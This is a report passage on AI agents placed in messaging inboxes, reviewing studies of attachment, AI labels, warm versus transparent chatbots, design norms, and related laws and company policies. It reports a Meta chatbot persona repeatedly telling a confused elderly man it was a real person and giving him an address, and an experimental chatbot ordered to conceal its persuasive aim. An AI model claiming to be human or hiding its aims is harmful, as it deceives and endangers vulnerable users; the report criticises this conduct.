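| Number of children | 1,000 | about 81 | about 304 |
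| Of whom vulnerable | 188 | about 32 | about 77 |
| Share who were vulnerable | 19% | 40% | 25% |

My AI's users were much closer to the general population than Character.AI's, so studies of companion apps will probably overstate how often the typical user of an inbox agent becomes attached. Companion apps are also designed to encourage attachment, with romantic roles and characters that say they miss the user, which adds to the overestimate. In the four-week study of My AI, no participant described a strong bond, which is consistent with this.

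My AI had reached more than twice as many vulnerable children as Character.AI, so even if those children became attached to it only half as often, the number attached would be about the same for both apps. A company looking at the typical user would see little cause for concern, even though a school counsellor could see as many troubled pupils as before.

Companion-app studies could understate the risk in some respects. Someone who tires of Replika can delete it and won't see it again. But Snapchat kept My AI at the top of the chat list for users who didn't pay to remove it, so a user who lost interest in March would still find it there after a break-up in June. The low return rate in the Replika trial is partly due to participants having to open a separate app, which they wouldn't need to do for an agent in their inbox.

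Yet the Australian survey gives little sign that children confide more in agents placed near their friends. Of the children who had used ChatGPT, 49% had used it for at least one personal purpose, such as asking for health advice or talking about their feelings. The figure was 45% for companion apps, 28% for Meta AI and 26% for My AI, which appears among children's friends. Microsoft's Copilot, which isn't in anyone's friends list, had a similar figure to My AI, at 24%. Children probably used ChatGPT more often, though, which gave them more chances to ask it something personal. The comparison is evidence against a very large effect of placement, but differences in how much children used each tool could easily hide a modest one.

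### Comfort and dependence

Selection bias exaggerates the benefits of companion apps in some studies and the harms in others. People who find a companion comforting keep using it and answer surveys about it, so the survey of Replika users probably overstates the comfort a randomly chosen person would get. Lonely people are also more likely to seek out a companion, so users would be lonelier than non-users on average even if the app had no effect on them. Zhang and colleagues cite studies linking companions to reduced loneliness and others linking them to greater loneliness, and selection bias could partly explain both results.

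In trials that assigned people to use a chatbot, the average effects were close to zero. Loneliness fell slightly in the ChatGPT trial, but that trial had no group without a chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused the drop. The Replika trial did have such a group, and loneliness did not differ significantly between groups. There is therefore little support for the claim that an agent in the inbox would make its users less lonely. There is only slightly more support for the claim that it would make the average user dependent, because dependence in the ChatGPT trial was low and heavy use could be a cause or a result of dependence.

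Some people do become seriously dependent, as the Reddit posts show, but the trials were too short and too small to measure how often. A chatbot can comfort someone who is also dependent on it. A teenager who talks to a chatbot at two in the morning may feel better that night but be too tired for school the next day. Researchers who ask only whether the chatbot helped would count this as a benefit.

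The harms are also unequal. A user who hoped for company and didn't get it has lost a few evenings and can stop, while one who has come to depend on an agent may give up sleep and friends for it, and can lose it overnight when the company changes the model. A company that adds an agent to everyone's inbox makes this trade-off for people who never asked for it, including those it would harm most.

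## Interface norms for developers

Companies that put an AI agent in people's inboxes decide what it looks like, when it writes and how easily people can remove it. The safeguard companies and legislators use most is the AI label, which is cheap to add but can only help people who don't already know they are talking to an AI.

### What an AI label changes

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with the same chatbot, which argued on behalf of a campaign and tried to change their minds (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). About a third saw no label. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

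On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position when they saw no label, 13.1 when they saw the label, and 6.3 when they saw both the label and the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed.

This was not because people overlooked the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But 98 to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. A label could therefore have informed only about ten of the 509 people in the unlabelled group. The instructions probably worked because they gave people information they didn't have. But they included the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so the experiment can't show which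 mattered most.

An older experiment found that disclosure did make a difference. In *Should a Chatbot Disclose Itself?* (De Cicco, Costa e Silva and Palumbo, 2020), 160 Italians with Facebook accounts shopped for food with a scripted chatbot. Half of them read beforehand that they would be dealing with an artificial agent, and the bot then introduced itself as a chatbot. They felt less social presence than the other half, trusted the retailer less and liked it less. The published statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.45, 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. These sizes are uncertain because the analysis adjusted for whether people had realised that the system was artificial, which is what the disclosure was meant to change.

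The two experiments are compatible if fewer people recognised a chatbot in 2020 than in 2026, but they also differed in task, wording and country. The Italian result suggests why a company might prefer not to label its bot. De Cicco and colleagues also cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the call sooner and bought less.

Labels should therefore matter most where people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. A third of the people who talked to HeartBot took it for a human, and so did the woman who reported noise to the police chatbot Wout. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the same reservation about public feeds, where readers may have no other way of knowing who wrote a post.

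### Repeated reminders

Some laws require reminders during long conversations as well as a notice at the start, but there is much less evidence about the reminders. The banner in the British experiment stayed on screen throughout and had no effect, but those conversations lasted only a few messages and nobody was attached to the chatbot.

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turned to a chatbot because no person was available may take the reminder as confirmation that they have no one to talk to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect less risk in less emotionally intense conversations and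 call for research on the timing and wording of reminders.

Their argument that reminders are ineffective is better supported than their argument that reminders are harmful, because people who choose a companion chatbot know what it is. Teenagers on Reddit grieved for chatbots they knew were artificial, so a reminder would have told them nothing new. The argument that reminders are harmful is still a hypothesis, which a company could test by randomly varying when reminders appear and comparing how people feel, how long they stay and whether they contact anyone else. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that product teams also ask how often an AI should remind users that it isn't a person.

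### A warm chatbot and a candid one

Developers can also build the notice into the way the chatbot writes. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Parents and children read two invented chats in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says that it cares, is proud of the pupil and is always there to listen. In the transparent version, it mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through and what research shows. Both chats are about 175 words long and end with the pupil planning to speak up.

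| Children's average rating, 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.7 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.7 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.4 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.3 |

The gap in human-likeness is about twice as large as in the 2025 experiment with 2,400 people. Reading two contrasting chats in a row probably exaggerates the gap, since each child could see what the researchers had varied.

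The children in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have found the transparent chatbot less helpful than the other version. Its average rating was 0.41 lower, and that difference would be more than three standard errors from zero even in the least favourable case, where every child who rated one version high rated the other correspondingly low. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both versions similarly helpful, because the difference was not significant in a test that allowed for other characteristics of the child. Developers should still expect some users to complain that a transparent chatbot is less useful.

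Among children who gave a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% chose the relational one. Children who preferred the relational chatbot had family relationships about 0.5 standard deviations worse, and anxiety about 0.6 standard deviations higher, than those who preferred the transparent one. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent version, so these estimates are imprecise. They suggest that warm wording appeals most to children who may have fewer people to talk to.

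The transparent chatbot was impersonal as well as honest, so the study can't show which quality put children off. A chatbot could say that it has no feelings and still respond kindly when a child describes a bad day. Kim and colleagues didn't test that version, which a careful developer would most want to try.

### Big sis Billie

A case in Facebook Messenger shows how a label can fail someone who needs it. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set out to catch a train to New York to meet a woman he had been messaging. He fell on the way and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that the woman was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Wongbandue had had a stroke, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening.

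Meta had labelled Billie as AI. Text at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the bot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. The chat was at the top of his inbox, just above those with family and friends.

Wongbandue asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and the bot assured him that it was and gave him an address. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if it hadn't. Nobody can know that, given his confusion, but her point about the design is sound, because when he was uncertain he asked the bot, and its answer contradicted the label. Meta's internal rules at the time did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people. Meta declined to comment on his death.

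The case can't show how often people make this mistake, or whether a chatbot in a separate app would have misled him too. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Reuters that putting chatbots among direct messages makes them seem even more human, because people have learned to treat that space as personal. This is plausible for Wongbandue, whose main social outlet apart from his wife and children was Facebook. In July 2026 Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cited the Reuters report in letters to chatbot companies about older users.

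### Eight norms and their support

The table lists eight norms developers could adopt. Support for a norm is direct if researchers changed the feature itself and measured the outcome the norm is meant to affect. It is indirect if the evidence comes from a related feature or setting. A norm supported by principle alone depends on an argument about what users are entitled to.

| Norm | What it is meant to prevent | Support |
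|---|---|---|
| Separate agents visually from people | Mistaking an agent for a person | Indirect |
| Don't pin the agent by default, and let users remove it | Contact that users never chose | Principle |
| Limit human names, faces and claims to feelings | Belief that the agent is human or can feel | Direct for wording, mixed for names and faces |
| Limit unprompted messages | Guesses about the agent's motives, and use driven by notifications | Indirect |
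| Show who asked for an action | Blaming or trusting the wrong party | Indirect |
| Give each group member a say over message processing | Analysis of messages without the writer's agreement | Principle |
| State data use in the thread | Assuming that the rules for friends' messages apply | Indirect |
| Set stricter defaults for minors | Heavy use by those most prone to attachment | Indirect |

### In the chat list

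Developers could visually separate agents from human contacts by giving them their own section of the inbox, a differently shaped picture, or an AI label that stays beside the name while the conversation scrolls. Bots should never have a blue tick if users read it as proof of a real person. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study in which people often treated a chatbot as a human partner, similarly recommends making the system's "bot-ness" explicit while keeping the benefits of a human-like interface.

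The British experiment suggests that nearly all users already know the agent is an AI. But if one in a hundred didn't, an app with 500 million users would have five million people under a false impression, and correcting it would barely inconvenience the others. No experiment has tested putting agents in a separate section of the inbox, which might also make them harder to find.

Leaving the agent unpinned and letting anyone remove it for free would deal with the complaints about My AI. The main drawback is that companies would lose some users. The norm could also hurt people who, like the students in Lahore, discover AI tools only because an app displays them. Showing the agent as an ordinary row that users can delete would keep most of the benefit of discovery.

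Removing an agent can be painful for people who have become attached to it, so the app should make clear whether deleting its row also deletes the chat history. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companion chatbots be easy to leave and never act needy or jealous. Nobody has measured how being able to remove an agent from an inbox affects trust or attachment, so the norm rests only on the principle that people should control who is in their contact list.

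### In the messages

The evidence is strongest for limiting agents' claims to have feelings. In the study of adolescents, the relational chatbot seemed more human and emotionally closer than the transparent one, but the two also differed in other aspects of style. The evidence on names and pictures is mixed, so banning first names would inconvenience everyone for an uncertain gain.

A ban on claiming to be human takes nothing away from honest users. People enjoy role play, and a character who keeps denying being a person could spoil the story, so the bot could stay in character until the user sincerely asks. It is sometimes hard to tell a sincere question from a line in a story, but a man who asks several times whether a character is real before travelling to meet her is clearly sincere.

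*Remini* (2025), a chatbot that helps friends and family share memories in a Telegram group, playfully reminds people that it isn't human, for instance by saying that it has been enjoying its virtual garden. The joke is gentler than a warning, but it may encourage the false belief that the bot enjoys things.

Unprompted messages leave users to guess why the agent wrote. Developers could restrict them to things the user has asked for, such as price alerts, and give the reason in each one. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, the IBM employees found a talkative agent distracting, and the Meta employees got alarming messages about their bank balances. None of it shows that people would attribute fewer intentions to an agent that sent fewer messages. The restriction would also stop an agent from pointing out a double booking that its user hasn't noticed.

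### Actions and data

Developers can usually show who asked for an action by adding a line such as "Ana asked for this at 14:05" or "Sent under a rule you set on 3 September". In Borges's groups, such a line would have told his friends whether he or the agent Liv had chosen the restaurant. Remini makes this similarly clear because people summon it by typing commands that the whole group can see. The British experiment gives some support for showing this information, since telling people about a chatbot's purpose changed how they responded, while telling them about its identity did not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly once they knew the chatbot's instructions.

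This norm could embarrass owners, who may not want a group to see every instruction. The line could also be false if the company doesn't record the cause accurately. Muse's explanation of how it knew about a columnist's conversation shows why the stated cause should come from the software's logs and not the language model.

Letting an agent into a group is different from letting it store what people write, so members should have a say over whether it processes their messages. Requiring everyone's agreement would be the simplest rule but would exclude agents from most large groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten members of a group will agree only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It is more workable for the agent to skip messages from people who refuse, or for people to hide single messages with a tag like the one in Google's trial. Both approaches have gaps, because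 other members may quote or answer a hidden message. The agent will also miss context and give worse answers. People who never see the setting need protection too, which is an argument for skipping their messages until they agree.

Developers could put a statement about data use beside the reply box, where users see it as they type, rather than at the top of a thread, where it scrolls away. It might say "Snap keeps this chat and uses it to choose ads". Nearly all the participants in the four-week study of My AI were unsure how Snap used their chats. People also act on what a chat tells them about data, since some felt safe with a chatbot that claimed to forget. The statement must therefore be accurate, and it may discourage some people from asking for help they need. Users may stop noticing it after a week, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect would happen with their own notice.

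### Defaults for minors

California has turned this norm into detailed rules. Under Adam's Law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), companion chatbots will start with memory and push notifications switched off for users under 18. A session can last at most an hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day on one company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings. Users aged 16 or 17 may reopen old conversations if the company doesn't use those conversations to build lasting profiles.

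The rules target features that earlier evidence links to attachment, such as a shared past and messages that invite users back. Anxious children are drawn to warm chatbots, which is another reason to be stricter with minors. But nobody has published a trial of these defaults, and the one- and two-hour limits are based on judgement. A teenager who reaches the limit on one company's chatbot can also switch to another's.

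The main objection is to age checks. A company must use age signals from the phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the children's protections. Some adults will therefore lose memory and notifications unless the company learns their age, and teenagers whose parents never link an account can't change anything. Teenagers with nobody to talk to might also be hurt most when the session ends.

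### The case for a familiar, warm agent

Someone could accept all the evidence in these experiments and still oppose most of the norms, because familiar interfaces reach people whom separate apps don't, such as the students in Lahore. Putting an agent in a distinctive section of the inbox might also make it easier for a suspicious relative to spot when a woman shares a phone with her family.

Warmth also helps some people. The children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse relationships at home, so making every chatbot impersonal would most hurt those with the fewest alternatives. Research also does not show that warmth harms the average user. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of Replika would probably have detected an average harm large enough to justify restricting everyone, and it found none.

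Finally, adults can enjoy a human-like partner while knowing it is artificial, much as they enjoy a novel. The Replika and ChatGPT users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed knew their chatbots were artificial and that only people could fill certain gaps, yet they described real emotional depth. One valued the "right to turn Replika off", which human relationships don't offer. On this view, a reminder every three hours treats competent adults as if they were confused.

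These are good reasons against requiring bots to be cold or to give frequent reminders. They are much weaker against the other norms, several of which give users the control this argument depends on. People can knowingly enjoy a human-like partner only if the bot doesn't deny being a bot, and they can turn it off only if the app lets them. Letting users delete a thread, or telling them how a company uses it, doesn't make the bot any less warm.

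Yun and colleagues propose a compromise they call translucent design. The agent stays in character, but users can ask at any time what it remembers, what it is trying to do and what its limits are, and can adjust these. The reveal at the end of their study reassured some people and disappointed others, which is a reason to let people choose when to see this information. Transparency on demand doesn't help those who never think to ask, so it is better suited to disclosing an agent's conversational goals than its identity or its use of data.

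### What the law requires

Laws mostly address whether users know a contact is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where the AI's identity is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in that context. The article doesn't prescribe an interface, so a line of text at the top of a thread and a permanent mark in the inbox might both comply.

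California's SB 243, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. My AI probably falls under it, while Muse is harder to classify. Companies must display a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and must have a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide. For minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and periodically remind users of this and to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

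Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those provisions for minors. Besides the default settings, companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from telling a child that they are human, conscious or capable of emotion, from expressing romantic interest, and from suggesting that the child needs to return often. Companies may not use personal information from a child's chat to target adverts, but they may show adverts that match an interest the child mentions in that session. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes his case.

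California may require no periodic reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The design duties start on 1 July 2027, but the clause that deletes SB 243's reminders for minors has no start date of its own. It may therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, since most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass.

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026). It requires a notice at the beginning of a conversation and at least every three hours. That interval suits someone who spends an evening in a companion app, but a person who exchanges a few messages a day with an agent in an inbox might never reach it. It is also unclear when a conversation begins in a thread that stays open for years.

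China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, with pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and whenever the provider detects signs of excessive dependence. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and make emotional companion services easy to leave. Targeting reminders at dependent users is reasonable, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to hurt these same users.

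The American rules would have done little for Wongbandue even if they had applied to him. His chat already opened with a notice, and the whole transcript was about a thousand words, probably too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. California's ban on claiming to be human protects only children, unless a company gives everyone the children's protections because it can't or won't determine their ages. The tests in California and the EU also depend on what a reasonable or well-informed person would think, which is a poor guide to what a man with failing cognition will think. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to keep the notice in view.

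### What Snap, Meta and OpenAI promise

Snap's commitments for My AI mainly concern warnings about its answers and users' ability to delete conversations. Snap's privacy policy still allows personalisation based on those conversations. Snap also originally let only paying subscribers remove the bot, which goes against the norm on removal.

Meta follows more of the norms with Muse. Users opt in to the Instagram thread and approve what Muse sends, and Meta says their conversations stay out of its advertising systems. But Muse is designed to write unprompted, and users can give it any name and face. Meta's record with personas is worse. After questions from Reuters in August 2025, the company deleted internal rules that had allowed romantic role play with children, but at that point it kept the rules that allowed it with adults. A Reuters reporter found Billie still suggesting dates four months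 after Wongbandue's death.

OpenAI's commitments mostly concern how its models behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of that behaviour, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The honesty value counts against a bot claiming to be human, but a general value is harder to test than a specific ban. A document about model behaviour also can't settle where an app displays the agent or whether users can remove it. Beyond model behaviour, OpenAI chose not to let ChatGPT use or create memories in group chats, and it supported Adam's Law.

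Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether an agent's row has a delete button, and a researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand times whether it is human. Checking whether a conversation reached an advertising system requires company records that regulators, but not users, can demand.
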